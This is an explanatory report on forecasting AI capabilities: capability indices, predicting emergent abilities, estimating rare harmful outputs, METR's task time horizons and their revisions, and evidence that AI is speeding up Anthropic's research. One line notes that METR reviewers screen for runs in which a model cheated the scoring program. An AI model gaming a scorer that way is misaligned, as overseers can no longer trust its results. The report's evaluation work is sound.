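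A single number also hides differences between fields. Lee calculated separate indices, on which GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170 but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The benchmarks in the index lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models. The index could rise quickly while a model's ability to help in a biology laboratory stayed the same, or that ability could rise quickly while the index stayed the same.

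The index is better at predicting results on tasks similar to those it is built from. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for 85% of the variation in the length of software tasks that models can complete, compared with 62% for the typical individual benchmark. But they chose the test models at random instead of holding back the latest ones, so the 85% figure doesn't show how well the index would predict the next model. The index and task length also depend on many of the same skills, so faster growth in both is not two independent pieces of evidence. For a specific danger, the index is most useful as the naive rule that a specialized indicator has to outperform.

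### Abilities too weak to show up in a score

Some abilities, which researchers call emergent, seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. For example, a small model and one several times larger might both score zero on a test, while a still larger one does well. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores gives no warning of such an ability, because those scores are all zero.

A score of zero may only mean that success is rare. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method for measuring how rare. A model attempts the same question until it has succeeded once or twice, or has made about 100,000 attempts. If it took *K* attempts to get *r* successes, the estimated probability of success is *r/K*. Researchers repeat this for several small models with the same training recipe, fit a curve to the estimates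 and extend it to a larger model.

The curve follows from the scaling law for loss. To give a correct answer, a model has to produce a whole series of correct tokens, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each token. If every token becomes steadily more likely as the model grows, the result is

probability of success = exp(−c × N^(−α))

Suppose that a model with 0.1 billion parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one with 0.4 billion succeeds once in 1,000. Those two measurements are enough to determine *c* and α, and the formula gives the remaining rows of this invented example:

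| Parameters | Chance of success per attempt | Likely score on 100 questions, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0.001% | 0 |
| 0.4 billion | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1.6 billion | 1.6% | 1 or 2 |
| 6.4 billion | 8.3% | 8 |
| 25.6 billion | 22% | 22 |

Someone who saw only the last column would think that the ability appeared from nowhere. The middle column had been rising all along.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict how well the largest would write short programs. Their prediction was off by 0.05%. They say they could make this prediction before training the largest model, but they published it together with the result, so outsiders cannot check which came first. OpenAI had earlier reported a similar success for GPT-4, but *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that OpenAI did not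 disclose its method and accepted that some abilities were still unpredictable.

The forecast also covered only a small increase in scale. The series included a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the last step was at most a 1.6-fold increase in size, or about 2.6-fold in compute. On some other tasks, success rose faster than the formula allows, and a forecast from small models would have been too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a warning system. PassUntil is also unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, where guessing hides any faint ability, and it needs a quick way to check 100,000 answers. That is possible for programs, which a computer can test, but not for laboratory procedures, which someone would have to carry out.

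Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned models that did no better than chance on a task, training them further on examples of it. After fine-tuning, the sudden improvement on the task appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would, and how much weaker depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. They fitted a curve to results from different amounts of data to predict where the improvement would appear without fine-tuning.

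In some cases, the researchers correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. They backtested the method on four well-known benchmarks, chosen because large models had already improved suddenly on them. Since the researchers knew the ability would appear, the test gives little evidence about how often the method would raise a false alarm for an ability that never appears.

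Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute in large training runs doubles about every nine months, so a fourfold margin in compute would give about 18 months of warning. But Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods also make each operation six times as productive every year. Effective compute would then grow about 15-fold a year, and the same margin would give only about six months. A developer that needs ten months to confirm a warning and build a safeguard, as in the earlier example, would be too late. The sixfold figure is very uncertain and progress is uneven, so the real lead time could be considerably longer or shorter.

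### How often the extrapolations fail

Researchers selected the tasks behind these successes, and performance is less predictable across a broader range of tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie and colleagues examined two existing collections of models and found that, more often than not, performance on a task followed no predictable law as models grew. On some tasks it jumped suddenly, on some it got worse before getting better, and on others it showed no trend at all. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites their finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Even where a law existed, a change in the training data or the experimental setup could make it disappear. The two collections may share some peculiarity that affects the results, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques might overcome the problem.

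*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) offers an explanation of why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, while loss depends only on the probability of the right text. For example, a small model might give the correct answer a probability of 30% and one particular wrong answer 35%. In a larger model these might be 40% and 45%, and in an even larger one 50% and 30%. The probability of the correct answer rises by ten points each time, but only the largest model gets the question right. To predict that jump, a forecaster would also have to know how the probability of the wrong answer changes, which can't be worked out from the scaling law for loss.

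Ruan and colleagues' results do not contradict this. They predicted scores from other scores, which already reflect the effect of the wrong options and of each developer's methods, whereas Lourie and colleagues asked whether performance could be predicted from size or loss. Predicting from other scores is easier, but only a prediction from size or loss could give a warning before a model exists.

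More recently, researchers have tried to make the second approach work in two steps. They first predict the loss from compute, which can be done reliably, and then predict ability from the loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that supports the second step. Models with the same loss had the same abilities if they were pretrained on the same data, even when they differed in size, architecture or the way they divided text into tokens. A developer could use this result within a single project, where it controls the data. The result helps much less with the next generation of models, because developers usually change the data, and it is of almost no use to outsiders, who rarely learn a leading model's loss. It also covers only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that accounts for much of the recent progress.

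### Rare behavior in a model already built

Even a model that already exists can be hard to assess, because its developer may test a few thousand requests before release and users may then send billions. If the model behaves dangerously in fewer than one in *n* cases, a test with *n* samples will usually find nothing. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, such a test cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20, although the difference could be decisive with enough users.

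*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) calculates the probability *p* that each test request will produce a harmful answer, rather than recording whether it did. Almost all these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones form a pattern. If each *p* is converted to −log(−log *p*), the share of requests above a given level, plotted on a logarithmic scale, falls in a roughly straight line as the level rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the test requests with the highest values and extend it to levels that no test request reached.

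Suppose that 10% of test requests have more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and 1% have more than a one-in-10,000 chance. The line then predicts that about one request in 5,000 has more than a 1% chance. A test of 1,000 requests would probably contain none of these, while a million requests from users would contain about 200.

Jones and colleagues compared such forecasts with sets of requests up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They could predict how often the riskiest requests would occur even when the test contained none. A simpler but reasonable method, which assumed that the probabilities followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, badly underestimated them. This was a backtest, however, because the researchers already had the larger sets.

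The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did. Attackers instead keep looking for a request that works and then share it. The forecast also applies only to the model the developer tested. The warning has to come before release. In the invented example, a popular service would receive its first request above the 1% level within minutes.

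## The length of software tasks AI can complete

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures models in human working time, a more familiar unit than points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

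The chart of this trend became one of the best-known in AI, and people use it to make forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. We can now check those extrapolations against newer models.

### From timed tasks to a trend

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable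 measurement and uses an expert's estimate.

METR then gives a model tools and runs it six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program. The next step is to fit a curve for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, *h*, is the 50% time horizon, because the right-hand side is zero when *t* equals *h*. An invented model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.7 would have these chances:

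| Human time | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but explained in a January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026) that they are not fully independent estimates, because it cannot fit the top and bottom of a two-parameter curve separately. If the next model improved only on four-hour tasks, the curve would flatten, and the model's 80% horizon could fall even though it was no worse at short tasks.

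At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate averages 50% across tasks but can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs at one task therefore provide much less evidence than one run at each of six tasks.

Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

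log₂(h) = a + (release date) / d

where *d* is the doubling time. Release dates play no part in estimating the horizons themselves, so the method does not build in the exponential growth.

### The first year of the forecast

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of about one hour. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would be 2^(12/7), or 3.3, hours a year later. If it doubles every four months, which fits the more recent models better, it would be 2^(12/4), or 8, hours.

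*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of the length of software tasks that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, can complete as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Growth from one hour to 12 in a year is a doubling every 3.3 months. The doubling time would be about five months at the low end of the interval and about two months at the high end.

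Published estimates for Opus 4.6 differ because METR added the model to the chart on 20 February, then corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026), so the earlier figure for Opus 4.6 could have been as high as 15 hours.

The seven-month trend was far too slow on either figure. METR had published it before the outcome, so this is close to a prospective test. The starting point is uncertain too, since METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 106 minutes, the seven-month trend gives 5.8 hours, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6. But METR measured both models on many of the same tasks, so it is unlikely that its estimate was much too low for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and much too high for Opus 4.6.

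The four-month trend did better, but it was partly fitted to models from the same year. A forecast made earlier is a fairer test. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that year's doubling time at around 135 days. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was then 138 minutes, so six months of growth at that rate would have given about 5.9 hours, half the later estimate for Opus 4.6. METR has since raised its GPT-5 estimate to 214 minutes. Starting from that figure gives 9.1 hours, which makes the old forecast look more accurate than it was.

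Forecasts have also been too high. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the length of tasks AI can complete would jump to about eight hours by August 2025, but it did not.

### A forecast withdrawn after seven weeks

On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the longest time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest, at about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. The forecast is easier to score than most in this field because it specifies a measure, a date and probabilities.

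Cotra withdrew the forecast on 5 March, when Opus 4.6 had already reached half the median with ten months to go. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally because the interval was so wide, and also looked at the individual tasks. METR's collection had 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler to very precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, though it might no longer be possible to measure by then.

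Cotra also asked whether the measure makes sense at that length. A team can divide a month-long project in a way that it can't divide the debugging of one failing test, and almost every project that takes years consists of smaller pieces. METR's definition doesn't treat easily split work as one long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If nearly all long projects can be split, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by giving the parts to copies of itself. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Still, a model could be able to do very large projects well before its measured time horizon is that long.

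### How the choice of tasks moves the trend

In early 2026, METR replaced its original collection of tasks with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The models were largely the same, but the trend changed:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth in a year, original tasks | Growth in a year, version 1.1 |
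|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |

The first row could hardly have changed, because both columns use the same estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not re-test. In the second row, the line became steeper because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

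METR points out that 131 days lies within the original 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks had not changed. A shift nearly to the edge of the interval is therefore more surprising than it would be if all the tasks were new.

The starting year affects the forecast even more than the choice of tasks does. With version 1.1, a trend starting in 2019 implies that the horizon will grow less than fourfold in a year, while one starting in 2024 implies 17-fold growth. Both starting years are defensible, as were many of the choices that Coqueret varied in regressions of stock returns.

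METR more than doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It had measured human completion times for only five of the 31, compared with six of the original 14, and estimated the rest. The newest models' horizons depend most on these long tasks. If the estimates are too high, the newest models look more capable than they are and the trend looks too steep.

Changing the software that connects a model to its tools also affected the estimates somewhat. On the original tasks, the change raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered the estimate for GPT-4o from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. Much of this was chance variation between runs, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software. METR concluded that the change of software explained only a small part of the difference between the two versions.

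### When the tasks run out

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most tasks in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. By then the best models solved most of them, so the estimates became less precise. The upper end of the interval was 2.3 times the estimate for Opus 4.5 and 5.5 times the estimate for Opus 4.6. Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more, which is why the correction in March changed the estimates for recent models more than those for older ones.

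On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". It added no further models to that version of the chart. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the true horizon would have more than tripled between 8 May and the next update in November, and the chart would not have shown the increase.

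Saturation makes a ranking of models less useful, but it is a more serious problem for a warning indicator, because an indicator that stops working at 16 hours gives no warning of anything that requires completing 40-hour tasks. METR could see saturation coming as the number of unsolved tasks shrank, and it was already prioritizing harder evaluations in early 2026, but building them still took most of the year.

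### The November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new collection includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. The length of tasks AI can complete, called its time horizon, was still growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

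That gives a second test of the trend, this time on data from after version 1.1. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. A year of growth at the three rates that METR published with version 1.1 would have produced:

| Doubling time | Models used to fit it | Horizon expected in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 19 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 37 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 93 hours |

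A working week is about 40 hours, so the middle rate came closest. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra before November, so actual growth was somewhat faster than the table suggests. METR had not said which of the three rates it expected to continue, so a forecaster could have picked any of them and been wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The comparison also combines results from two different sets of tasks, and the last change of tasks shifted GPT-5's result by 55%.

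Cotra's January forecast now looks too low, but less so than it seemed in March. With a few weeks left in the year, the time horizon is about 40 hours, which was Cotra's original 80th percentile. The revised guess of more than 100 hours currently looks too high, although METR may still measure a stronger model released before the end of December. Cotra replaced a forecast that was too low by a factor of less than two with one that may be too high by a factor of more than two, after a single estimate with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

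A company that gets the doubling time wrong will also misjudge how long it has to prepare. The time horizon must double 5.3 times to grow from one hour to 40. Counting from February 2025, it would reach 40 hours in March 2028 on the seven-month trend and in November 2026 on the four-month trend. If the four-month trend held, a company that had used the published seven-month trend to schedule a safeguard for models of that strength would have been about 16 months late.

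### Reanalyses by outsiders

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this with METR's results for 26 models. It estimated how hard each task was for AI from the models' successes and failures, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

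To check whether the flexible curve was fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, keeping related tasks together, and predicted each group from the other four. The curve predicted better than the straight-line method on all 12 of their measures. Estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly GPT-4-era models, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

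Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they calculated each model's ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. The chart therefore seems to record accurately how good models have become at these tasks, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading. However, the two researchers see no reason why the straight line relating task length to difficulty should continue past 30 hours, where their data end. If month-long tasks are barely harder than week-long ones, a model could progress from the shorter tasks to the longer ones very quickly, and if they are much harder, progress could appear to stall.

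The shape of the trend over time is just as hard to settle. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable models to the version 1.1 data that matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. For example, if every doubling takes four months, the horizon grows eightfold in a year. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it grows about 10-fold in the first year, and METR's intervals are too wide to tell the two curves apart. After two years, the second curve is 6.5 times as high as the first. METR found in its original paper that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date), but that comparison went only up to March 2025.

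METR also treats the human times as exact, which is another weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, recalculated the trend with uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons were much less certain. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR's average leaves out people who would have needed longer. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

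These two results are consistent, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling time of 3.6 months it would move the date at which models reach any given horizon by only a little over four months. An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious because it changes the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which only METR has the data to check. If METR's best engineers tended to work on the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be faster than the published one.

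### What METR says the number means

METR warns against several common misreadings of its chart. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. For some kinds of task, length isn't a good guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time had little correlation with AI success in video understanding, and a study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of jobs.

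The people METR times have also never seen the project before, like a freelancer or a new employee, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take in a familiar job. Most real work is also less tidy than the tasks. Models did worse on messier tasks in the original study, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of letting a program check it. METR studies judgment separately, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the effect of AI on research. Other evaluators calculate horizons for cyberattacks.

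All the forecasts above use earlier time horizons to predict a later one. They do not test whether a model with a 40-hour horizon is dangerous, and METR has not specified a horizon at which models become dangerous.

The chart is also an unreliable way to detect new capabilities as soon as they appear. METR tests only some of the notable models, and a full evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR adds a model's horizon to the chart only after the model is public, and by then the developer may have been using it internally for months.

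## Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic has set a threshold for the danger that AI will speed up AI research. If AI systems do enough of the work of improving AI, progress could speed up enough that every other dangerous capability arrives sooner than planned for. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about the threshold pace. Anthropic may therefore have reached the threshold, so researchers can now check which earlier indicators predicted this.

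### The acceleration threshold

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
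- Automation of research is a plausible explanation for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples in a normal year and better methods make each operation three times as productive, so "effective" compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

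A sustained acceleration is hard to observe. "Aggregate capabilities" can't be measured directly, so someone has to choose an index. The rate that Anthropic would have achieved without AI is also a guess, because its staff have been using AI all along. And a sustained acceleration looks much like one unusually good model until several more models have appeared, and the threshold may have been crossed well before then.

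A lower threshold could give an earlier warning. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, the lower of which was the ability to fully automate entry-level research. In its current policy, Anthropic writes that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds "may be sensible".

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews with employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the effort as equivalent to two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

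Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates for its own models, including unreleased ones. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

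When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was also fairly slow. The policy compares the current rate with the *fastest* sustained rate, so a slow baseline makes a doubling easier to find.

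The shape of the rise is uncertain too. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a one-time jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos models, plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the same scores quite well. METR argues against a jump alone, and results from the newest unreleased models support a lasting change. But if the new slope continued, a jump followed by a 1.63-fold acceleration would fall short of the threshold.

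Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press) that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the other factors alone would have made progress 1.2 times as fast. METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's contribution, with one saying that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

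Outsiders can't check the full argument because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. The public figures are good evidence of some acceleration, but the claim that progress has doubled depends heavily on METR's judgment of data that only METR and Anthropic can examine.

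### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

Cotra (2026) read the public assessment alongside the policy and concluded, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Earlier that week, Anthropic had stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

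Both statements are compatible with METR's numbers, because the best estimate of about two is right at the threshold and the plausible range extends well below and above it. The policy's wording favors Cotra, since Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling and AI only has to be a plausible cause. But the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic, so the company and an outsider can disagree about whether the same estimate meets the threshold.

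When models cross the threshold is just as uncertain. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa describes a private version in which the company put its central estimate just below twofold and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

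If they had, Anthropic's statement that it might "imminently" do so came more than three months late. Outsiders had even less chance of noticing in time. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Anthropic had published estimates of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7 with two recent models, and adding newer internal models raised the figure to 1.9. An index can therefore confirm an acceleration, but it gives the public little or no advance warning when the models that show the acceleration are still secret.

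### How much faster researchers would have to work

Most of the earlier indicators measure how much AI helps people with their work, which is different from how fast models improve. Cotra explains why researchers must work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress.

In Anthropic's example, effective compute has to grow 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. If training compute still triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers must make three years' worth of improvements in one year. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times the normal rate, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

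Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labor and experiments matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods = labor^½ × experiment compute^½

If compute for experiments stays the same, tripling the rate of research progress requires nine times as much labor. Later improvements are also harder to find, so the speed-up from AI must keep growing to maintain the new pace.

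| What has to speed up | Cotra's estimate |
|---|---|
| Overall progress in capabilities | 2 times |
| Improvement in methods | 2 to 3 times |
| Researchers' work, at the start of the acceleration | 4 to 9 times |
| Researchers' work by now | About 10 times |

These numbers depend heavily on labor's exponent. If it were two thirds instead of a half, tripling the rate would take only about five times as much labor. Cotra notes that the final figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in October. However, that estimate came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR gave the results little weight.

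Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier questioned an even smaller figure, a fourfold gain. Taken literally, this means that AI is as useful as having employees do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post called this very unlikely for Anthropic's models at the time. The disagreement matters because a fourfold gain is the smallest that would double progress in Cotra's model.

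### What developers believed and what trials measured

People's reports about their own speed may be unreliable. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on their own projects and could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

A developer who relied on such beliefs would have raised a false alarm in 2025. The trial's result was right for the models and people it tested, but it soon went out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, reports that newer models were materially speeding up developers. This was several months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it gave some warning, although METR could no longer measure the effect reliably.

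Some developers refused to take part in the trial, or withheld tasks from it, because they expected AI to help so much that they did not want to work without it. This can make the measured time saving too low. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save 60% of the time on three of them and 10% on the other seven, an average of 25%. If the developer withholds the three that AI helps with most, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%. Many developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, so the time a task took from start to finish was no longer a good measure of how much work they had put into it.

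METR has since tried a design that reduces both problems. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR asked everyone to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model, and randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had to work without AI, and METR counted only the hours each person actively worked. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task that suits AI well, and it compares two models rather than AI with no AI. METR published it on 30 November, too late to warn of anything that happened by October, but repeating the task with each new model could produce a useful series of measurements.

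Surveys are cheaper and give a longer record. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. They estimated that it had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The March 2025 estimate covers roughly the period when the randomized trial found a slowdown. The groups were different, but the contrast suggests that the survey estimates may be too high. Respondents also forecast that AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, which METR can check against later answers but not against actual output.

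In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence because it had few respondents and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that appeared later, but said Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. It asked the company to report more leading indicators. Six months later, METR estimated that such partial acceleration had doubled the pace of progress.

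Anthropic also found that its employees merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but it acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what the figure implied for research as a whole. Every economic model Kwa tried gave a more than twofold speed-up for researchers, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

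Kwa's estimate came out in July, about when METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the threshold, and other METR staff disagreed with the estimate. Even if it was right, a doubling of researchers' output is well below the fourfold to ninefold increase that Cotra's model requires. The amount of code rose early enough to justify a closer look, but that rise could not show whether overall progress was about to double.

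### Tests of research skill

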